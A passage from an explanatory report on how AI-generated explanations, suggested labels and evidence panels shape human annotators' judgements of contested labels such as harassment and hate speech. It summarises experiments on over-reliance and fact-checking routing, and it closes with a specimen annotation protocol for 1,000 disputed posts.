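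Or it could argue for the verdict, for example by saying that people may criticise politicians but nobody should have to face a hostile crowd whenever she goes out to dinner. This may persuade Ben to give more weight to the minister's freedom to go out than to other people's freedom to protest. But an AI asked to defend the opposite label could just as easily write that someone with power over other people's homes has to put up with some noise at dinner.

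Most explanations combine evidence, an assumed conception of the contested concept and an argument for a verdict. An example is "This is harassment because it encourages people to pursue the minister in her private life." An annotator who sees that the part about her private life is accurate may accept the rest too.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far AI-written arguments move people's judgements. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one on social situations and one on general knowledge. For each question, they used the answer the test accepts and one it counts as wrong. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer's plausibility. People then rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for, the argument against or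 both. The researchers compared these 3,000 new ratings with earlier ones made without arguments.

One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. This would make the answer less plausible if it were true of the person in the question, but the argument adds no evidence that it is.

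The table gives the average change in rating, with the social questions first and the general knowledge questions second.

| Arguments shown | Accepted answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments against the accepted answers lowered their ratings by more than a point, partly because these answers started above 4 and had a lot of room to drop. But arguments *for* the accepted answers also lowered their ratings, which the high starting point doesn't explain.

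Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as a conversation requires and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may infer that it is *at most* plausible. The wording of the scale makes this inference more likely, since "plausible" was its middle point, below "likely" and "very likely". Ratings moved towards that point, down for accepted answers and up for wrong ones, as this account predicts.

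The researchers offer this only as a possibility, and the experiment doesn't test it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of people may also have contributed to a drop this small. A simple test would be to have the AI argue that the accepted answers are "very likely" and see whether the drop disappears.

Language models that rated the same answers didn't show this drop. Their ratings of accepted answers rose after arguments in favour, so a team that tested its explanations on AI annotators would have missed the effect. If the effect also occurs in annotation, an explanation that a plainly hateful post "could be considered hateful" might make people less sure that it is.

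Accepted answers still lost about 0.7 points when the arguments for and against were shown together, because the arguments against were stronger. Showing both sides is therefore not equivalent to giving no AI help.

### Four experiments on toxic and hateful posts

The experiments on hateful posts are older and mostly used models that are now obsolete. They remain useful because each tested a different kind of explanation.

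Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested highlighted words as explanations in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They first had 54 people label each of 96 Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Another 480 people then guessed whether the share who had called a comment toxic was under 25 per cent, 25 to 50, 50 to 75 or over 75. These guesses could be scored as right or wrong about what the 54 people thought, but not about whether the comment was toxic. The researchers chose many comments that their model got wrong so that participants would have errors to catch.

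| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Same guess as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Seeing the model's prediction moved people's answers towards it, and adding the highlights made no further difference to either figure. Carton and colleagues suggest that the hard part of the task is judging how other people will take the offensive words, not finding them. Highlights show where the evidence is, but not how much it matters.

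Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw highlights without a prediction overestimated the toxicity of fewer comments than participants who saw only the comment, but underestimated the toxicity of more (35.3 per cent compared with 27.6 per cent). The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and readers may have paid less attention to unmarked words.

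*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested written explanations that named the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies, or gave a reason why the post was harmless. In theKEY study, 454 people acted as moderators and chose one of four responses to each of 30 posts, ranging from allowing it to blocking it. Some saw explanations written by two of the researchers, some saw explanations by GPT-3.5 and some saw none. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Others saw only the name of the targeted group and did no better overall than people without help.

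| Explanation | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 |
| By GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| By the researchers | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 |

The researchers' explanations helped participants judge difficult posts, but GPT-3.5's did not change overall accuracy. One post was a joke that in Alabama the dating site eHarmony and the family history site Ancestry are the same website. GPT-3.5's explanation described it as a joke about two unrelated websites and left out the insinuation that people in Alabama marry their relatives. Of the participants who read this explanation, 39.8 per cent judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who saw no explanation and 60.0 per cent of those who read the researchers' version. Yet participants found the two kinds of explanation about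 equally useful. Some 77 per cent of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations and 78 per cent of those who saw the researchers' agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

The human explanations succeeded, but the researchers who wrote them belonged to the team that selected the difficult posts and wrote the rules for judging them. The explanations may have helped people notice what a post implied, but they also conveyed the researchers' conception of toxicity, which was the standard the experiment used to measure accuracy. The more liberal participants scored higher than the more conservative ones, perhaps because they were better at spotting stereotypes or because they already shared more of the researchers' views.

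*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) used 100 tweets from HateXplain, including many on which the dataset's annotators had disagreed. The researchers had GPT-3 argue both that each tweet was hateful and that it was not. 
They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5, with three people rating each combination of tweet and explanation.

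| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled "normal" in HateXplain | Tweets labelled "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

The same tweets got an average rating of 3.64 or 2.73 depending on whether GPT-3 had argued that they were hateful or that they were not. When people saw both explanations, the average ratings were almost identical to those given without any explanations. This differs from Palta and colleagues' result, perhaps because the opposing arguments were closer in strength here.

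The study's best-known result is that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify about a fifth of the tweets. "Misclassify" means that the majority of three people who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three other people who saw none. But two groups would sometimes differ even without an AI. If 80 per cent of all possible annotators would call a tweet hateful, a majority of three will do so 89.6 per cent of the time, and two groups of three will reach different majorities 2 × 0.896 × 0.104 = 19 per cent of the time. Chance could therefore account for much of the fifth. It would also explain why many tweets still changed category when people saw both of GPT-3's shorter explanations, even though the average ratings stayed the same. The shifts in the averages are better evidence that the explanations influenced people.

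One tweet demanded that Nazis be banned before anyone worried about its writer's tweets. GPT-3 argued that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, which is an odd reading of a call to ban Nazis. It also argued that the tweet was not hateful because it made no derogatory statements about Nazis, which seems to assume that insulting Nazis might be hate speech. The survey defined hate speech as an attack based on attributes such as race, religion "or other identity factors", so it was unclear whether a political ideology counted. Annotators got an argument for each label but were not told whether the definition protected Nazis as a group.

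*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the last of the four experiments and the only one with professionals. Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts without help, a third with the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags on the parts of the post that mattered, such as the target and a dehumanising comparison. The tags made moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4 per cent) faster per post, while the policy text had no effect on speed. Neither changed accuracy, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately included wrong explanations.

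The policy text states a conception, but these moderators already knew the rules, and most consulted the text only when in doubt. The tags provide a modest benefit by connecting the rule to particular words, so the moderator doesn't have to search for them. This benefit may depend on good explanations, because Calabrese and colleagues used human-written ones after finding the best available model too unreliable. They also assumed that the policy gives each post one right answer, so the experiment does not show what explanations do when moderators dispute the policy itself.

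### What later work changes

Better models misread fewer posts. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged 80 per cent of the subtly toxic posts correctly, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-3.5, and today's models are far stronger than either. A current model would probably explain the Alabama joke correctly, so the older results underestimate how well AI can now point to evidence.

The quality of explanations is also harder to judge than was assumed in these experiments. In *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024), 15 AI researchers rated the usefulness and trustworthiness of explanations for abusive language before and after reading examples from four open models. Usefulness ratings fell by 48 per cent and trustworthiness ratings by 64 per cent. The models were weak even for 2024, and participants complained most about faulty logic and vagueness.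 But participants also rejected 39 per cent of the reference explanations, which the researchers had based on human annotations, so even a model that reproduced those perfectly would have disappointed them fairly often.

A more capable model doesn't help in the same way with verdicts on contested items. It may argue more persuasively for "harassment", but it can do the same for "not harassment".

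An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, so more recent experiments separate how often people follow correct advice from how often they override wrong advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) did this with 274 people in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* and found no benefit from showing important features, similar examples or both, compared with giving advice alone. Explanations that included examples were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

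### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger model and found a similar problem. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1 for 16 cars. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for exactly three quarters of them.

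Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts that GPT-5.1 had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, some also saw explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations. Each group had 60 people.

| Advice shown | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
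| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People followed correct advice 67.8 per cent of the time when they received the barest advice and 77.4 per cent when they received the richest. They also followed wrong advice more often with the richest advice, 64.6 per cent of the time compared with 56.2 per cent with the barest.

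With richer advice, people mostly just agreed with the AI more. They followed correct advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, whereas someone getting better at telling the two apart would follow wrong advice less often. The gap between the two rates, which reflects how well people discriminate, hardly changed, from 11.6 points with the barest advice to 12.8 with the richest.

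People given the richest advice still made more correct decisions than those given the barest, because the AI was usually right. The share of correct decisions is the AI's accuracy times the rate of following correct advice, plus the AI's error rate times the rate of overriding wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, this gives 61.8 per cent for the barest advice and 66.9 per cent for the richest. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right half the time, the richest advice would barely help, with 56.4 per cent correct against 55.8 for the barest. If the AI was right a quarter of the time, the richest advice would lower the share of correct decisions from 49.8 to 45.9 per cent. Someone who accepted every verdict in the experiment would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than the average in any group.

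The richest advice added both explanations and separate verdicts to the barest, and the separate verdicts account for more of the loss in error-catching. Averaged over people with and without separate verdicts, explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people recognise errors.

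The separate verdicts had their effect when they agreed. For those cars, people overrode wrong advice 25.0 per cent of the time when shown the verdicts, down from 37.5 per cent without them, although the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. People may have treated two verdicts from the same model as independent opinions. An annotator who sees a suggested label, highlighted words and a paragraph of reasons could make the same mistake, since all three usually come from one model and tend to support one another.

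Unlike car prices, contested labels have no experts who can say when the advice was wrong, so a team would see only that explanations made annotators agree with the AI more often. The team might mistake this for success, particularly since annotators tend to report more confidence after reading an AI's reasons, whether or not its label matches the reference.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations do not inevitably make people credulous. In their account, people weigh effort against benefits, if only unconsciously, when they choose whether to do a task alone, check the AI's advice or just accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

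As a simplified example, suppose the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a mistake is as bad as ten minutes of wasted effort. Accepting its advice without checking then loses the equivalent of two minutes on average. If doing the task alone takes five minutes and checking takes four, accepting is the best option. If a better explanation reduces checking to one minute, and checking reliably catches errors, checking is better.

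Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the path. In the largest mazes, which were slow to solve but quick to check, the path reduced over-reliance. Highlighted paths also worked better than written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

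Like Beck and colleagues, the researchers counted every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. That definition matters less here because they compared groups that solved similar mazes with and without explanations.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion from earlier research. They list 29 tests of AI explanations, on tasks from trivia to predicting reoffending. In eight of them, people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. In three of the eight, people did as well without the explanation. In the other five, the explanation let people verify the answer, as with the maze. They classify the highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification. However, they decided which explanations allow verification when the results were already known, and the line isn't always obvious, which weakens their argument.

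*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which seems to contradict the maze studies. The results probably differ because the explanations did. These explanations listed the features behind a prediction, and a person needs to know roughly what the answer should be to see that a feature is misleading, whereas anyone can see that a path through a maze crosses a wall. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but its tasks were finding the shortest route and correcting spelling and grammar, where people can check the answers themselves.

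For annotation, the theory predicts that explanations will help little with short posts. Reading an explanation of a tweet takes about as long as reading the tweet, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with moderators, explanations added about four seconds to a task that had taken 10.6 seconds. They can help more with long items, since a pointer to the one troubling sentence in a 40-page transcript can save an annotator an hour. This prediction only covers cases where there is something to check.

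### Which parts of a contested verdict people can check

Suppose the AI explains its label for the housing minister post: "The post encourages people to shout at a named official when she eats out. The guidelines count this as harassment. The minister's right to a private life outweighs the public's interest in protest." An annotator could check only some of this explanation.

| Part of the explanation | How to check it | What the check can establish |
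|---|---|---|
| The post is about when she eats out | Read the post | Whether the words are there |
| The post names her | Read the post | That it gives her office but not her name |
| The post encourages shouting | Compare it with other readings, such as a wish or a joke | Whether the reading is defensible, though perhaps not the only one |
| The guidelines cover this | Look up the clause | What the rule is, but not whether it is a good rule |
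| Privacy outweighs protest | Apply the same reasoning to similar cases | Whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether the weighting is right |

An annotator can check how the AI weighs privacy against protest by asking whether it would also call it harassment to urge people to shout at a landlord in a restaurant, or at a minister from another party. If the AI's answer changes when the cases don't differ in a relevant way, its stated reason doesn't fully explain its label. But an AI can pass this test by always putting privacy first or by always putting protest first.

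In a properly designed maze, only one exit can be reached without crossing a wall, so a valid path to it proves that the exit is right. But a contested post may have a sound explanation for each label. Another AI could accurately point out that the post threatens no violence, that the minister holds public office and that shouting at politicians is a long-standing form of protest. If the guidelines don't address public officials, both explanations may pass every check in the table, because the checks can rule out bad explanations but can't determine which of two good ones to accept.

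This limits the benefits we can expect on the cost-of-checking account. Easy checks should help annotators catch misquotations, invented rules and missed context, which are common enough to be worth catching. But they might also make the rest of the explanation more persuasive than it should be. An annotator who has confirmed the quotation and found the clause may feel they have verified the whole explanation, including its claim about which considerations outweigh others. No experiment described here tests this, but one easily could by pairing the same accurate evidence with opposite conclusions.

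The team needs to check whether the AI actually applies the definition it states. Fok and Weld argue that it hardly matters for decisions whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer, as long as people can verify the answer. This is reasonable for mazes, but an AI that claims to apply the project's definition of harassment may be following a notion it acquired in training. A single explanation won't reveal this, so the team still has to test the AI with rival definitions.

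Annotators need not ignore arguments, since a shrewd remark can change someone's mind rationally, as Gallie thought. But colleagues who argue well each persuade only a few people, and they do so in opposite directions. If a single model writes the explanations, every annotator reads the same argument for the same side. The dataset will then show how annotators judge the post after hearing one side of the dispute, even if they were convinced for good reasons. One remedy is to show annotators the evidence without the verdict.

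## Choosing what to show annotators, and when

Before a team decides to show evidence without a verdict, it has to decide whether its annotators need an AI's help. Help is most promising when annotators are applying a rule, often misapply it, and lack information that an AI could find. If the project wants their own opinions, a suggested label can only distort them. But an AI could still supply facts by translating slang or retrieving the conversation around a post, which may reveal that the writer belongs to the group that a slur targets. An annotator who learns this still gives their own, better informed opinion.

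The team can first test a sample of disagreements to see whether annotators make enough mistakes to justify giving them help. Even if they do, practice alone may be enough, as it was in the most detailed experiment on what to show annotators.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested ways for Google DeepMind to combine AI and human fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

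The researchers trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People hired online were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human labels for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest. This method, confidence-based routing, raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

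They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups saw different parts of its output and a tenth saw none, with about 72 people in each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 280 sentences.

| What annotators saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
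| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45 per cent is inferred from the paper's other figures, not reported in it. If annotators were right 69.8 per cent of the time overall and 86 per cent when the AI was right, they must have been right about 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Without help, people got 61.5 per cent of those sentences right. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the experiment had an answer key and a group without help.

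Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a good quotation is useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect.

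Next, the researchers collected more labels from people who saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, annotators without help were right about 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the less experienced group had been with quotations. Routing with these practised annotators was 90.3 per cent accurate without help and 90.5 per cent accurate with quotations, so the benefit of quotations had almost disappeared. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0 per cent. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the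 same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably makes routing look slightly more accurate than it is.

Every form of help took extra time. Annotators who were given quotations checked 14.8 sentences an hour, compared with 25.2 in the first round without help, although that round included many easier sentences. Search results without selected quotations took the longest and did not improve accuracy.

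### What the study leaves out about disputes

Annotators in the study could label a sentence "Disputed", but the researchers counted this as "Inaccurate". An annotator who recognised that experts were divided therefore got the same score as one who thought the sentence was plainly false. The fact-checkers behind the answer key couldn't choose "Disputed", and the AI never gave it as its overall verdict. The researchers also told annotators to treat an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. These simplifications are sensible for checking facts, but because of them the study can't show how help affects the way annotators judge a real dispute.

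Majority voting also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. In the round that produced the 91.3 per cent result, individual annotators with quotations were right 75.1 per cent of the time on the 280 sentences, and voting raised accuracy by more than nine points, to 84.5 per cent. Voting works well when people make different mistakes about the same fact, but not when they disagree about what harassment is.

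The study still gives good reason to withhold an AI's verdicts from annotators, since seeing its reasoning and verdicts together misled people even when a right answer existed. It gives less reason to expect that showing evidence will improve labels such as "hateful", or that an AI's confidence will identify the posts that need human judgement.

### Which items to send to people

An AI's confidence, measured by repeated runs, is how often it gives the same answer. This can be useful for factual questions if the AI is less consistent when it is wrong. But an AI that always puts privacy before protest might label the post about the housing minister "harassment" in 50 runs out of 50. Routing based on confidence would then accept that label without human review, although four of the ten annotators disagreed with it.

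*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested how well different signals identify posts that annotators disagree on. It used 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset that keeps each annotator's label, and the target was the quarter with the most disagreement. The score in the table is the chance that a signal ranks a post from this quarter above one from the rest, so guessing would score 0.50.

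| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one model | 0.64 |
| Votes of five prompted perspectives | 0.66 |
| Votes and similarity of reasons from the five perspectives | 0.72 |

The researchers created the five perspectives by telling five copies of one model to focus respectively on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. When they gave all five copies the same prompt, comparing votes with reasons no longer had an advantage. Asking a model to judge from different points of view therefore seems to matter more than asking it repeatedly.

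People disagreed most, on average, about the 127 posts for which the perspectives gave similar reasons but different verdicts. This resembles a dispute in Gallie's sense, where people recognise the same considerations but weigh them differently. The disagreement could also come from missing context. One of these posts complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality, without saying who they were.

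Having people review every post on which the perspectives split would also take a lot of work. Fewer than four of the five perspectives agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so people would have to review about three quarters of this sample. The share should be lower in ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless.

Another option is to compare the labels of different models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three human coders the same codebooks for texts from 14 political science studies. The models' labels differed more on texts that the human coders also disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues propose sending such texts to human reviewers, who can then improve the codebook. This works well for finding ambiguities, but it will miss a dispute if all the models give the same label. That could well happen, since GPT-4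 and Llama agreed with each other more than with the New York annotators.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in four small open models. The models were generally less certain about posts on which annotators disagreed. But when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for current models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites other research in which language models generally had difficulty predicting human disagreement.

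A team can combine these methods by sending a post to people if its label changes under a rival definition, or if models or perspectives disagree about it. It should also send a random sample of the remaining posts. If a tenth of those posts are in fact disputed, a sample of 70 has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of containing none of them. Several annotators have to label each sampled post without AI help, because one person's agreement with the AI is weak evidence that nobody would object.

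### What counts as evidence for "hateful"

In fact-checking, the evidence is usually outside the sentence being checked. To judge whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, an annotator needs a page about nutrition, which the AI can find. When the task is to judge whether a post is hateful, the annotator already has the post, so highlighting its words adds little. Muhumuza and colleagues found that more than half of the pairs of HateXplain annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words. Annotators can also disagree about whether highlighted words meaningfully explain a label, as they did in an example from *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) where the highlights included "boyscouts", "real" and "women".

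For a contested label, "evidence only" should therefore mean context, facts and the wording of the rules. The right-hand column of this table shows how easily one can include a verdict by accident.

| Evidence for the post about the housing minister | The same evidence with a verdict added |
|---|---|
| The post replies to a news story about evictions | The post exploits a news story to stir up hostility |
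| The writer posted the name of the minister's favourite restaurant an hour earlier | The writer is targeting the minister |
| The guidelines forbid urging others to confront a particular person, and permit calls for protest | The guidelines forbid this post |

The AI can still influence annotators by selecting which facts to show. If the panel mentioned the restaurant but not the evictions, more of them would probably choose "harassment", even though everything in the panel was true.

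An experiment on chatbot safety illustrates both the promise of showing evidence and this risk. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations from the DICES dataset were toxic. All saw how the dataset's largest demographic group, Asian millennial women with a degree, had labelled each conversation. For some conversations they also saw cues an AI had found in the text, and for others they saw a model's predicted label. They were right 60.9 per cent of the time with the cues, 48.2 with the predicted label and 49.8 with neither.

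Guo and colleagues counted a participant's judgement as right if it matched the majority of all the dataset's annotators, so a participant who noticed every cue and still agreed with the women rather than the majority would have counted as wrong. They had also trained the AI to select cues that help predict this majority when the demographic group's label is already known. The cues could therefore have worked by drawing attention to something people had overlooked, or by steering them towards the majority's conception of toxicity. The experiment shows that cues can change people's judgements more effectively than a verdict does, which is a reason to take care over who selects them.

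One precaution is to ask the AI which facts a supporter of each label would cite, then show annotators both sets in a single list without saying which label each fact supports. A person should check a sample of these lists for missing context and loaded wording. The selection still won't be neutral, since there may be a third position that nobody thought of, but one definition won't determine everything annotators see.

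### Judging first

A team also has to decide when annotators see the AI's output. Asking them to judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment that tested three forms of cognitive forcing. People decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, waited for it to appear, or chose whether to see it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced it most.

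Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. The methods failed particularly with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

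In Ashktorab and colleagues' own experiment, 34 people wrote customer support answers with an AI's help. Some added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two contradicted each other. Annotators who tick several themes could likewise keep their own choices and add all of the AI's, so the team should count added labels separately from replaced ones.

Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, had 18 people sort social media posts by relevance to a topic of their choice before seeing the AI's labels. Participants then changed, on average, only 16 per cent of their labels that differed from the AI's. No group saw the AI's labels first, so we don't know how much the order affected participants' willingness to change their labels. Participants may also have had good reason to ignore the AI's labels,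 since most used a short template as their prompt and kept the default model, the old GPT-3.5.

People who have committed to an answer may also defend it when they should change it. This is a form of under-reliance, which means rejecting help that would have improved one's judgement. In the DeepMind study, annotators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still got 14 per cent of the sentences wrong when the AI was right. When an annotator refuses to change a disputed label, we can't tell from the label whether they are being stubborn or hold a considered view.

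For contested concepts, the best reason to have annotators judge before seeing the AI's output is that it preserves their own judgement. The team records both the unaided label, *u*, and the final label, *f*, so it can go back to *u* if the AI turns out to have been misleading.

However, the first labels are independent only if the AI hasn't influenced the annotator. Someone who sees the AI's answer after labelling each post will soon learn what the AI tends to say. By the hundredth post, their "first" judgement may reflect the previous 99 suggestions. They may also put less effort into it if they know help is coming. Annotators should therefore finish a whole batch before they see any AI output. A separate group should never see it, so that the team can tell which changes in the labels would have happened without the AI.

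### Showing opposed explanations

A team that wants to show arguments could show one for each side. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this idea with 178 people, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI's prediction was wrong for eight of the reviews. One group saw only the prediction, and a second group also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw all of this, along with a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that one.

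People who saw the dissenting model agreed with the first model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only one explanation, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. If accuracy really stayed the same, then for every additional wrong prediction they rejected, they must also have rejected an additional right one. They were more sceptical, but not noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

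The disagreement between models seems to have mattered more than evidence for both sides. A fourth group saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model, and accepted more of its errors than the group with the dissenting model. However, the researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed. In most projects, models agree about most items, so a team would have to instruct one of them to disagree.

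Jain and colleagues tested a newer version of the idea by showing one group two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These annotators did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for unaided annotators (a difference that could be due to chance). They did no better than unaided annotators even when the AI's main verdict was right. The two outputs contained twice as much text as any other form of help, so people may have stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

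For contested labels, average ratings in the earlier experiment with GPT-3 were almost the same with arguments for both sides as without help. That could be acceptable if annotators understood the dispute better afterwards, but it is a slow way to reach the same labels. Such arguments are probably more useful to guideline writers, who need to know the best case for each rule, than to annotators with hundreds of posts to label. If annotators see them, the team should vary which side comes first.

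### A specimen protocol for 1,000 disputed posts

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, and earlier annotators working without AI help disagreed about whether each one was harassment. The platform wants to correct misreadings without erasing disputes. It recruits 100 new annotators from one pool and randomly assigns half of them to a group that will get AI help. Each person labels 100 posts, so every post gets five annotators from each group, the same number per group that Schroeder and colleagues used.

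Before labelling starts, the team has a model judge each post under two rival definitions of harassment and compile a single list of facts that supporters of either label might cite. A staff member checks 100 of the lists. The team stores the model's name, the prompts and both verdicts, but doesn't show them to annotators.

| Step | Group without AI help | Group with AI help | What the team logs |
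|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions of principle | Questions such as whether politicians must put up with protesters when off duty | The same | Answers |
| 2. First labels, for the whole batch | Post and guidelines | The same | Label or "cannot tell", confidence, one-sentence reason, time taken, order of posts |
| 3. Second look, the next day | Post, guidelines and their own first answer | The same, with the list of evidence | New label and confidence, time taken, sources opened, reason for any change |
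| 4. Opposed explanations, for 100 random posts | Nothing | One explanation for each label, in random order | Text and order of the explanations, and any further change |
| 5. Review of 100 posts that still divide annotators | Post and all ten annotators' reasons | The same | Whether each disagreement is an error, a difference of perspective or neither |

Annotators record their confidence before and after seeing the AI's output, as participants did in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Anyone who changes a label in step 3 chooses one of four reasons: "I misread the post", "I misread the rule", "I learned a new fact" or "I now weigh the considerations differently".

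Both groups take a second look because people change their minds when they reread a post, even without an AI. If only the group with help took a second look, the team would attribute all of that group's changes to the evidence. The team uses the stored verdicts to calculate uptake later. Step 4 comes after the step 3 labels are final, so the arguments can't affect those labels.

For step 5, the team can borrow a category from Schouten and colleagues, who called a disagreement "orthogonal" if the annotators gave different answers that were all correct. One annotator might choose "cannot tell" because the post doesn't name the minister, while another identifies her from the office she holds.

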